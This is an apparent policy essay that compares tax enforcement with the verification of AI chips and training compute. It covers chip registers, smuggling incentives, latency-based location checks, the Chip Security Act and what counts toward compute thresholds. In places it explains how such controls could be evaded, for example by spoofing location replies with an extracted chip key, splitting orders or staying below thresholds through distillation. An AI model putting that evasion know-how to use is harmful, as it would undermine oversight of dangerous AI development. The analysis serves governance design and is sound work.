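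Suppose fuel costs $3 a gallon before a tax of 30 cents. If retailers owe the tax and one hides a third of its sales, it pays an average of 20 cents a gallon and can charge $3.20, while honest rivals need $3.30. Competition then pulls the price below $3.30, and the honest stations lose customers. If the distributor owes the tax, every station buys fuel with the 30 cents already included, so no station can undercut the others by hiding sales. The state also has fewer and larger firms to audit. The NBER's *Point of Collection and the Pass-Through of Excise Taxes* (2013) notes that designers of a carbon tax face the same choice between charging energy producers and energy users.

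The drawback of collecting fuel tax early is that a distributor knows how much fuel it sold but not whether a truck or a boiler will burn it. The dye dealt with this by marking the fuel itself with its intended use. A company that sells AI chips similarly knows how many it sold but not what buyers will use them for.

### Avoiding a tax without hiding anything

Running a truck on heating oil is tax evasion, because the driver owes fuel tax and hides it. Tax avoidance is legal, but it can do as much damage to a tax when the thing being taxed is only a proxy for something else.

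England taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 until Parliament repealed the tax in 1851. Windows were a rough guide to the owner's wealth, and an assessor could count them from the street. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *The Window Tax* gives the rates for one period in the eighteenth century. Houses with fewer than ten windows were exempt. The tax was sixpence a window for houses with 10 to 14 windows, ninepence for those with 15 to 19, and a shilling (twelve pence) for those with 20 or more.

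Crossing a threshold raised the window tax rate on every window in the house, not only the new one. A ninth window was free, but a tenth cost 60 pence, because the owner then owed sixpence on all ten. Adding a fifteenth window raised the bill from 84 pence to 135, and adding a twentieth raised it from 171 pence to 240. Oates and Schwab (2014) found in local tax records that many houses had 9, 14 or 19 windows and few had 10, 15 or 20, as expected if owners were responding to the tax. People boarded up windows, and builders put up houses with very few, sometimes with none on whole floors, which harmed the health of the people inside.

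The window tax was among the easiest taxes to verify, but owners could still reduce it by bricking up windows. They did this without deceiving the assessor or losing any wealth, so better inspection would not have stopped them.

A threshold can have the same effect when it decides who gets inspected. Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found an unusual number of firms reporting revenue just below that threshold. The clustering was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. This makes sense if extra inspectors are a threat only where they have documents to check. A business paid in cash can hide its sales from a specialist almost as easily as from an ordinary tax office, so it gains little by staying below the threshold.

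Clustering just below a tax threshold doesn't show whether a firm has turned down business to stay small, which is avoidance, or left sales out of its accounts, which is evasion. It does show that people are responding to the threshold, because Spain has thousands of firms and England had even more houses. Only a few companies train frontier AI models. If two of them reported training runs just under a legal threshold, a regulator would have no smooth distribution to compare them with and couldn't tell avoidance or evasion from coincidence.

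### Wealth and profit that move abroad

People can move money in a bank account, unlike a window, to another country in seconds, and for decades rich households used accounts in places with strict bank secrecy. Opening such an account was usually legal, but leaving its income off a tax return at home was evasion. Before 2013, households held financial wealth equal to about 10 per cent of world GDP in tax havens, much of it undeclared, according to The Wire's summary of the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*.

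The Common Reporting Standard, which governments announced in 2014, turned foreign banks into third-party reporters. A bank identifies customers who live abroad and reports their accounts to its own government, which automatically sends the information to the customers' home countries. More than 100 countries and territories have begun requiring such reports since 2017. The EU Tax Observatory estimates that offshore evasion has fallen by about two-thirds in ten years, and that about a quarter of offshore wealth now escapes tax. Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* reviews research in Denmark suggesting that the exchange of information may have closed up to 70 per cent of that country's offshore tax gap.

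The estimated fall in evasion is one of the most encouraging results in the tax record, because it concerns the richest taxpayers and an asset that is very easy to move. Most of the remaining gaps occur where nobody reliable has a duty to report. Collin, an economist at the Observatory, studied leaked accounts from an Isle of Man bank that held wealth for residents of many countries that had joined the system. The rules excused the bank from reviewing or reporting 81 per cent of that wealth and passed the duty to smaller entities with weaker incentives to comply. Some of them may have reported properly, so the finding doesn't contradict the estimate, but it suggests that the estimate depends on reporters whom nobody watches closely.

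Some countries also stay outside the system. The Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026) points to jurisdictions that haven't joined, and to others that lack a reciprocal agreement with the United States, which runs its own system. The rich can also buy assets that banks don't report, and the *Global Tax Evasion Report* singles out real estate as a way people can still avoid and evade tax. Boas, Collin and colleagues found in data from 26 countries that cross-border financial wealth is still concentrated in tax havens, although owners can still report that wealth on their tax returns.

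Companies can avoid taxes more easily, because profit depends on prices, and a group of companies can set the prices it charges itself. A firm with $100 million of profit in a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent could set up a subsidiary where the rate is 5 per cent, transfer its brand name there and pay the subsidiary $60 million a year to use it. The group's tax bill would fall from $25 million to $13 million with no change to its factories, staff or customers. Whether this is legal depends on whether $60 million is a fair price for using the brand, and there is no market price to compare it with. The machine made to order raises the same problem, but with far less money involved.

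Rich countries have tried to stop profit shifting through the OECD, the group of mostly wealthy economies that also designed the bank reporting standard. The EU Tax Observatory judges the effort particularly disappointing and reports that profit shifting has soared since it began. Profits are harder to check than bank balances because banks have records of their customers' balances, but no outsider has a record of what a company's profit in one country ought to be.

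### Six tests for an anchor

These cases suggest six tests for any quantity that a government might base a tax or rule on. The first four concern whether an authority can measure the quantity reliably, and the last two whether measuring it still achieves anything.

1. An independent record. Someone who wouldn't gain from a false figure keeps a separate record of the quantity, and the authority can obtain it. Employers do this for wages and Hong Kong's customs service did it for China's imports.
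2. Few reporters. A small number of organisations handle the whole quantity, as ports and fuel distributors do. They are cheaper to inspect, and large ones find it harder to keep a fraud secret.
3. A common unit. Two honest people measuring the same thing would get the same number. Gallons of diesel pass this test, and the value of a brand name doesn't.
4. Hard to hide or move. The person who owes the duty can't easily conceal the quantity, relabel it or shift it to another country.
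5. Hard to do without. People can't get the same result with less of it. Windows failed this test, since an owner could brick up a few and remain just as rich.
6. A lasting link to the purpose. The quantity continues to track whatever the rule is for, even as technology and habits change.

Avoiding a tax is easy to confuse with a change that makes the taxed item a poor measure of what the tax is meant to reach. An owner who bricks up a window is responding to the tax. But if glass had become so cheap that poor families could afford as many windows as rich ones, windows would have stopped being a guide to wealth even though nobody was avoiding the tax. A diesel tax meant to charge for road use has a similar weakness, because electric trucks use the roads too.

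Sometimes avoidance is also the purpose of a rule. A government that taxes carbon wants people to burn less of it, whereas one that taxes windows for revenue loses money when people have fewer of them. A compute threshold works if an AI company stays below it by building a weaker and safer model, but it fails if the company gets the same dangerous abilities from less computation, even if the company reports every operation honestly.

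The grades below apply the tests to five tax bases.

| Tax base | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Strong: employer's report | Fair: many employers, but far fewer than workers | Strong: money paid | Strong, except for cash wages | Fair: perks, or work as a contractor | Strong: it is the income itself |
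| Imports | Fair: the exporting country's record | Strong: a few ports | Strong by weight, weak by value | Fair: false labels, third countries | Fair: buy from elsewhere | Strong for revenue, fair for protecting industry |
| Fuel | Strong: sellers' accounts, plus dye | Strong if distributors pay | Strong: gallons | Fair: undyed substitutes | Fair: more efficient or electric vehicles | Fair: a stand-in for road use |
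| Self-employment income | Weak: often none | Weak: every owner reports alone | Fair: sales are clear, costs are arguable | Weak: cash | Fair: work or earn less | Strong: it is the income itself |
| Corporate profit | Fair: sales but not costs | Strong: large firms owe most of it | Weak: depends on internal prices | Weak: subsidiaries abroad | Weak: same business, less taxable profit | Fair: taxable profit drifts from real profit |

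These are judgements, and the tests come from the same cases, so the cases should be expected to fit them. The tests do help to separate explanations that the raw misreporting rates combine. Wages and self-employment income, for example, track the purpose of an income tax equally well, so the large difference in how accurately people report them has to do with measurement. Italy also has this problem, and Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) write that the undeclared share of income that no third party reports may well exceed 40 per cent there.

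Corporate profit tax offers the most useful warning for anyone designing rules for AI companies. The profit is reported by a small number of large, professionally audited firms, which are about the best reporters a tax office could hope for. Much of it still escapes tax. Having few reporters makes checking cheaper, but it doesn't help much if they can legitimately choose the number they report. Imports have the same problem on a smaller scale, since customs officers at one port can count crates accurately and still accept absurd declared prices for the contents.

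The grades also depend on how much there is to gain from a false report. In China, evasion barely changed with the tax rate when rates were low, but rose sharply once they passed about a third of the goods' value. AI companies currently have little reason to misstate how much computation they used, because crossing California's threshold mostly means publishing documents that the largest developers would find hard to avoid publishing anyway. They would have much more reason if a high figure could delay a release, as it might under the MONITOR Act. Honest reporting under today's light rules is therefore weak evidence that companies would report honestly under strict ones.

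## AI chips

AI chips are physical objects that can carry serial numbers, and each has an owner and a location. A rule on chips applies to this stock of objects, not to the computing work they do. An inspector can therefore count a company's chips without reading its computer logs. The count shows only how much computing the company could do, since a stock of 20,000 chips is the same size whether the chips run constantly or stay in their boxes.

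Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for regulating AI through hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that computing power is detectable, because large clusters need a lot of electricity; it is excludable, because governments can stop people from buying advanced chips; it is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and operations; and its supply is concentrated. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control in these ways.

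The argument for a register of chips needs three premises:

1. A handful of firms make the chips and their key parts.
2. An authority can follow each chip from the factory to its owner.
3. Training a dangerous model takes a large number of these chips.

If all three hold, a list of chips and their owners would include everyone able to train a dangerous model. The evidence about the factories is good, but the evidence about what happens to chips after the first sale is much weaker.

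### Which chips to count

American export controls restrict chips based on their computing performance, and any such limit gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that fall just below it. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip links. The US government tightened the rules a year later to cover them.

Consumer graphics cards are a harder case because they do the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre chips and millions of people own them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how to enforce international AI agreements, counts only AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI work. It leaves open whether consumer cards could also be used to break an agreement. At present, large models are difficult to train on consumer cards, which have less memory and slower connections.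 But engineers are learning to train models on machines that exchange data only occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have used these methods to pretrain models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on machines spread across continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody yet knows whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

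If a consumer card did a quarter of the work of an H100, a developer would need 80,000 cards to match 20,000 H100s. A register of every gaming card would have to cover millions of households to find that buyer. Sellers could instead report only bulk orders, but then the buyer could split the order among several shops.

The count should include older data-centre chips, because enough of them can do the work of newer ones. They are harder to monitor because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they lack the built-in security features that many monitoring proposals rely on. Sensors outside the chip that measure its power use or network traffic might cover them, but researchers haven't established that this works in every case.

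### Few factories

Only a few companies can supply key parts of the AI chip supply chain, which makes it easier for an authority to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, a class that includes all modern AI chips.

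An authority could also compare the records these firms keep. Suppose a chip design needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers report sending 600,000 stacks to a packaging plant for that design. The plant should then report about 100,000 finished chips. If it reports 80,000, an inspector can ask about the missing 20,000 before anyone has sold them.

China is trying to build its own supply chain, and Huawei already designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce. Ansari cites assessments that disagree about how far China has come. One describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, another finds domestic chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs, and a third puts self-sufficiency years or even decades away. Export controls may also affect China's progress. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up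 the rival's chip industry, while very loose ones let smuggling persist.

Chinese-made chips matter little to a rule about American developers, who don't buy them, but they matter a great deal to an international agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex. However, a Chinese factory can escape a register by operating openly and declining to report, and U.S. officials have no license to refuse for a chip that never leaves China. An agreement that included China would need Chinese officials to count their own factories' output and some way for other countries to check the count.

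### From the factory to the owner

The research group Epoch AI has tried to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to owners Epoch AI couldn't identify.

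The chips' locations are much less clear. Epoch AI has identified data centres that house only about 15 per cent of them, or roughly 3 million. A government could find more, because the project looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Still, an inspector could know that a company owns 500,000 chips without knowing where they are.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, about 5 per cent of the total. Americans misreport pension and interest income at a similar rate, which is good compliance for a tax but a large gap for AI safety. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s, they would make 50 clusters of 20,000, each big enough for a 10^26 training run. They probably belong to many different owners, though, so the million is better read as a limit on how many chips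 could be hidden than as an estimate of how many are hidden.

A government register could do better than outside researchers because it could follow individual chips. The factory would record each chip's serial number, and every later holder would report receiving, transferring or scrapping the chip. Because labels can be changed, some proposals would identify chips by tiny accidental differences in their circuits that are unique to each chip. Ansari rates a chip register as feasible in the near term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science.

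The buyer and the seller would both report each chip sale, as they do under value-added tax. But a chip buyer would have no tax to reclaim, and so no reason to insist on registration. A buyer who planned to smuggle the chip would want to avoid it. Chipmakers could give buyers a reason to register by refusing repairs and software updates for unregistered chips. This would annoy honest owners with poor paperwork, but it would make unregistered chips worth less.

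Chips sold before the register opened would be missing from it. Owners could declare them, and officials could check the declarations against chipmakers' old sales records, but second-hand sales would be hard to reconstruct. The missing chips would become a smaller share of the total as factories made new ones, but their absolute number matters more. A million unregistered chips could train the same model whether they were 5 per cent or 1 per cent of the world's stock, and a stronger one as training methods improved. Owners would eventually retire these chips as they wore out or became too expensive to run compared with newer ones, though that would take years.

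A register of owners would also miss people who rent chips. At a December 2026 hearing, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, referred to reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Smuggled chips

At the same hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days earlier he had spent more than 11 hours answering questions from House members. A top House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

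*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Huang's defence that Nvidia didn't know. Congress is still investigating whether that is true. Either the company best placed to report on chips lost track of some after selling them, or it knew and had a reason to keep quiet. In both cases, a chipmaker is a weaker outside reporter than an employer. Employers have a reason to report every dollar of wages because they deduct wages from their taxable profit. A chipmaker earns money on each sale and may lose the next one by asking where the last shipment went.

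There is no reliable count of smuggled chips, and prosecutions give only a partial idea of the scale. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. These are allegations, and the dollar figure doesn't show how many chips were involved. If each AI chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, an illustrative price, the total would be about 62,500 chips. That is 0.3 per cent of the world's stock in Epoch AI's figures and about three times the number in the 20,000-chip cluster above.

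Earlier assessments that smuggling was small may therefore be correct but not very reassuring. Ansari quotes Belfield's judgement that most analysts considered the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". That judgement concerned whether export controls were holding back Chinese industry as a whole. A safety rule has to account for the largest single cluster that smugglers could supply, which could be dangerous even if few chips were smuggled overall.

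### Why smuggling pays

An export ban gives smugglers much the same incentive as a very high tariff. If a chip sells for $30,000 where it is legal and $60,000 where it is banned, a smuggler gains $30,000 on each one, the same as an importer who avoids a 100 per cent tariff. In China's trade data, evasion rose steeply once taxes passed about 34 per cent of the goods' value.

Let m be the extra price in the banned country as a share of the chip's cost, and let F be the fine as a multiple of that cost. A smuggler who succeeds gains m. One who is caught loses the chip and pays the fine, a loss of 1 + F. If p is the chance of being caught, smuggling pays on average when

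(1 − p)m > p(1 + F), or p < m/(1 + m + F).

If the fine is twice the chip's cost, smuggling at a 100 per cent premium is profitable unless the authorities catch at least a quarter of shipments. At a 34 per cent premium, they would need to catch only about one in ten. Prison sentences, which the formula leaves out, lower both figures, as do bribes and payments to middlemen, which reduce the smuggler's profit.

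An importer facing a high tariff can pay it, but a buyer facing a ban cannot legally buy the chip and must get it from a smuggler, rent it or settle for a weaker one. The legal supply of weaker chips therefore affects the reward for smuggling. The US government allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, case by case, and a bill called the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

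Congress was preparing tighter limits on chip exports in December 2026. RIA Novosti reports in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that House Republicans published a text of the annual defence bill that would cap Chinese purchases of certain chips at half of what American customers buy. It would also require the Commerce Department to deny all licences to sell the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Officials could check the cap against chipmakers' sales records, but those records would list a chip smuggled through Singapore as a sale to Singapore. Tighter limits would also tend to raise chip prices in China, making smuggling more profitable, unless buyers switched to Chinese chips.

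### Checking where a chip is

Authorities could detect smuggled chips if they could check the chips' locations remotely. The best-developed method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so if the exchange takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150t kilometres away.

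If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler could relay messages through a computer in Singapore to a chip in China, but the round trip would take more than 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and any further delay would only make the chip look farther away.

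The method is weaker when the reply is slow. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network might take 20 milliseconds to reply, which proves only that it is within 3,000 kilometres of the landmark, a range that includes parts of China. The authority therefore needs landmarks close to the data centres it checks. Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 study Ansari summarises, estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. They also found that the H100 already has security hardware that could sign the replies.

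Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make a cheap computer answer location checks in its place. A smuggled chip might also never reply because its new owner keeps it offline. A missing reply is only a clue that a chip was smuggled, since honest owners also unplug machines and chips break. Location checks and registers are much more useful together, because an official can ask the last recorded owner of an unresponsive chip to produce it.

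None of this shows what a chip is computing or who it is computing for. A chip that responds promptly from a licensed data centre in Malaysia could be training a model for a customer in any country.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to detect illegal diversion reliably, using techniques that are feasible at the time.

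The bill could produce accurate or poor records, depending on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip as options. Location signals would give the government a record that the owner couldn't easily alter, much like an employer's wage report. A company statement would rely on the owner's word, as income reports from the self-employed do.

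Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. The objection doesn't depend on legal expertise. The Danish tax agency guarded against the same problem by giving taxpayers no warning of its first round of audits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about it. Sputnik notes that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location-tracking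 technology, so they also have an interest in the outcome. Foster's account is more plausible than the association's, because the light-speed method has a modest cost and the H100 already has security hardware.

Lawmakers had been considering adding the act to the defence bill since the summer. On 3 December, Scott backed including a group of chip bills. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

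Even in its strictest form, the act would do little to help enforce a safety rule for American AI companies. It covers chips that go abroad, while the largest American developers do much of their training in the United States. It also appears to leave out chips already in foreign data centres that never change hands. A safety regulator who wanted a register of domestic chips would need a different law.

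### What the chips could report themselves

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related mechanisms that researchers have proposed for governing AI and rated how close each is to use. The ratings are based on published research rather than tests of the devices, and they follow the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table separates the mechanisms that depend on records, people and laws from those that need the chip itself to do something. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

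| Readiness | Depends on records, people or law | Depends on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; software that recognises training in cooperative data centres; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; export controls; cloud companies refusing customers; reporting rules | None |
| Near term | Chip registers; identity checks on cloud customers; limits on cluster size; fuller controls on chip production | Location checks by software; basic proof of a chip's identity and settings |
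| Needs research and development | None | Counters for operations; proof of how a training run went; off-switches; licences that the chip enforces; location hardware that resists tampering |
| Speculative | None | Training that starts only with several parties' approval; built-in limits on links between chips |

Every method usable today for verifying AI chips depends on honest record-keeping or in-person inspections. No device that would remove this dependence yet exists in a form that regulators could trust.

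The most ambitious on-chip mechanism is a counter that adds up the chip's operations. Petrie has designed one version from thousands of small security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the chip from working properly until a new licence arrives. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for defences against someone who works out the chip's secrets by measuring its power use.

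Another design seals a single supervising processor in a case with the AI chip. One case would be easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker would need to break only one thing, and nobody has measured how much the supervisor would slow the chip down. A cheaper option uses performance counters already in the H100. Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest to tamper with.

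The security these devices need depends on who is trying to cheat. A company avoiding paperwork will mostly attack the software, which existing protections can resist. A well-funded group might open a few chips, and a government with a specialist laboratory could defeat almost any protection on a single chip. But altering thousands of chips one at a time is impractical even for a government. The greater danger is that someone secretly changes the design before the factory makes a whole production run. Ansari suggests designing chips so that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with nuclear inspectors' seals, because an unbreakable chip is unrealistic.

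Some governments would also refuse to buy chips that another country could switch off. Sharing control among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out the details. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's review came out, the controls would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making competitive chips without them.

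### How chips do on the six tests

The grades differ so much between kinds of chip that a single row would mislead.

| Chips | Independent record | Few reporters | Common unit | Hard to hide or move | Hard to do without | Link to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI accelerators from today's main suppliers | Strong to the first sale, weak after it | Strong: a few factories and memory makers | Strong for a count, fair for computing speed | Fair: smuggling continues, and location checks are not yet required | Fair: renting, consumer cards, better methods | Fair: shows capacity but not use |
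| AI accelerators already sold | Fair: old sales records | Fair: large owners hold most of them | Strong for a count, fair for computing speed | Weak: about a million may be untraceable | Fair | Fair |
| Chips made in China | Weak for foreign authorities | Fair: few factories, but they answer to Beijing | Fair: performance is harder to confirm | Weak without China's cooperation | Fair | Fair |

AI chips, like other imports, are easy to track while they are in a few factories and ports but hard to track once the buyer has them. Unlike with ordinary cargo, engineers can build in a way to verify a chip's location. Congress could use this to create a better record than customs has for clothing or furniture, and it would cost very little compared with the price of the chips.

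The link to purpose is harder to improve. Chip counts will track danger less closely if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. At peak speed, 200 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about 58 days, and one proposed treaty would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The 62,500 chips in the illustration above would supply thousands of clusters of that size, so a register would need to be almost perfect to be useful. At the larger scale covered by today's American laws, a register could be far from perfect and still help a regulator identify, for example, an owner of 50,000 chips that has never reported training a model.

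## Training compute

Training compute is a flow, meaning work done over time, whereas a company's chips are a stock. For one training run, the total is

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average. It is usually well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and sometimes break down.

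Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and utilisation is 35 per cent. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million, or about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 33 days but reaches only about a quarter of California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold, the developer would need about 37,000 chips for the same 90 days, or 11 months with the original 10,000.

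An inspector can count chips and days, but utilisation is in the developer's logs. The formula still gives a ceiling if the inspector assumes every chip ran at full speed. A company with 5,000 H100s could do at most 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so it can't have crossed 10^26 in that time unless it had other chips. The ceiling doesn't help with the largest developers. A company with 500,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in under a week at 35 per cent utilisation, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing.

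The developer can also estimate the total from the model's design. A common approximation for pretraining is six operations per parameter in use per token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 300 billion parameters on each of 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, which is again 2.7 × 10^25. An inspector with access to both sets of records could ask about any large difference between the two estimates.

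Both methods depend on everyone defining an operation the same way. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, since 8-bit numbers are shorter and less precise. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). An outsider who knows the chips, days and utilisation but guesses the wrong precision could therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of two to four. Some chips also use different basic steps. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, whose basic step does more work than the matrix multiplications on an ordinary AI chip.

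### What belongs in the count

The choice of what to count used to matter little, because pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of the compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly to avoid remeasuring a model after each round of fine-tuning. In a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued that pretraining compute had become a much worse guide to what a model can do. Compute rules cover Google, so it has an interest in this argument, but most of the essay's evidence comes from published benchmark scores.

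Reinforcement learning is the biggest change in how training compute relates to capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o more training in reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, although the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This slightly overstates the effect of training, because o1-high also spends more time thinking about each question. Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A threshold based on total operations counts compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning equally.

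Compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which is the same work as running it to serve customers. An inspector who looked only at the chips' activity might not be able to tell training from ordinary use.

Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, also makes training compute harder to count. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI puts the cost of generating this data at about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, did not. A developer that generates data with another company's model, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's GPT-4o for phi-4, may not know how many operations that took.

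Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, can leave even more compute out of the count, because current rules typically count only the smaller model's training run. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a teacher and then 5 × 10^24 on the smaller model. The smaller model's count would be half the EU threshold, though much of its ability came from a run that used 20 times the threshold. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

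Developers also run many experiments that never become part of a product. A hundred failed small runs may teach engineers how to make the final run succeed, but there is no obvious way to divide the compute they used among the models that benefit. Counting all of it towards the next model would greatly inflate that model's total, while counting none would omit much of the compute that made the model good.

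Finally, another firm may modify a finished model. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* dealt with this by testing whether the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at market prices for cloud computing. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines instead make the modifying firm responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm could improve a model substantially and still stay below that threshold. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent, and Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth of the compute used in pretraining.

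| Computing work | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | An operation differs between chips |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Adds more ability per operation, and looks like ordinary use |
| Generating synthetic data | Not named | Counted | Another company may have generated it |
| Training a teacher model | Not named | Not named | The student inherits the ability |
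| Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning | Not named | Not named | One reward model can serve several products |
| Discarded experiments | Not named | Not named | Nobody can assign them to one model |
| Modification by another firm | Unclear whether the firm inherits the original total | New provider above a third of the original compute | Small modifications can add a lot of ability |

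The EU's rule addresses some of Epoch AI's criticisms because it is open-ended. It counts the activities meant to improve a model before deployment and gives pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning only as examples, so a regulator could argue that reward models belong in the count too. But a developer can't be sure of its own total until someone settles what else the rule includes. No wider definition would account for the fact that an operation spent on reasoning training improves a model more than one spent on pretraining, or for the effect of tools. Epoch AI notes that a model becomes much more capable with access to a coding environment or a web browser, neither of which adds any training compute.

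### The case for a threshold

The argument for a compute threshold is that models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous, that developers can count compute before a model exists, and that only a few companies can afford the largest runs. A regulator can then watch those companies closely and leave everyone else alone.

The strongest part of the argument is that training compute can be measured. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, agrees that developers decide in advance roughly how much compute to use, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across organisations. An outsider can also use the ceiling calculation above to rule out most companies without seeing any logs.

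The link between compute and danger has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum user backslashN. By that count, many of the 2026 Claude models wouldn't need a transparency report under SB 53.

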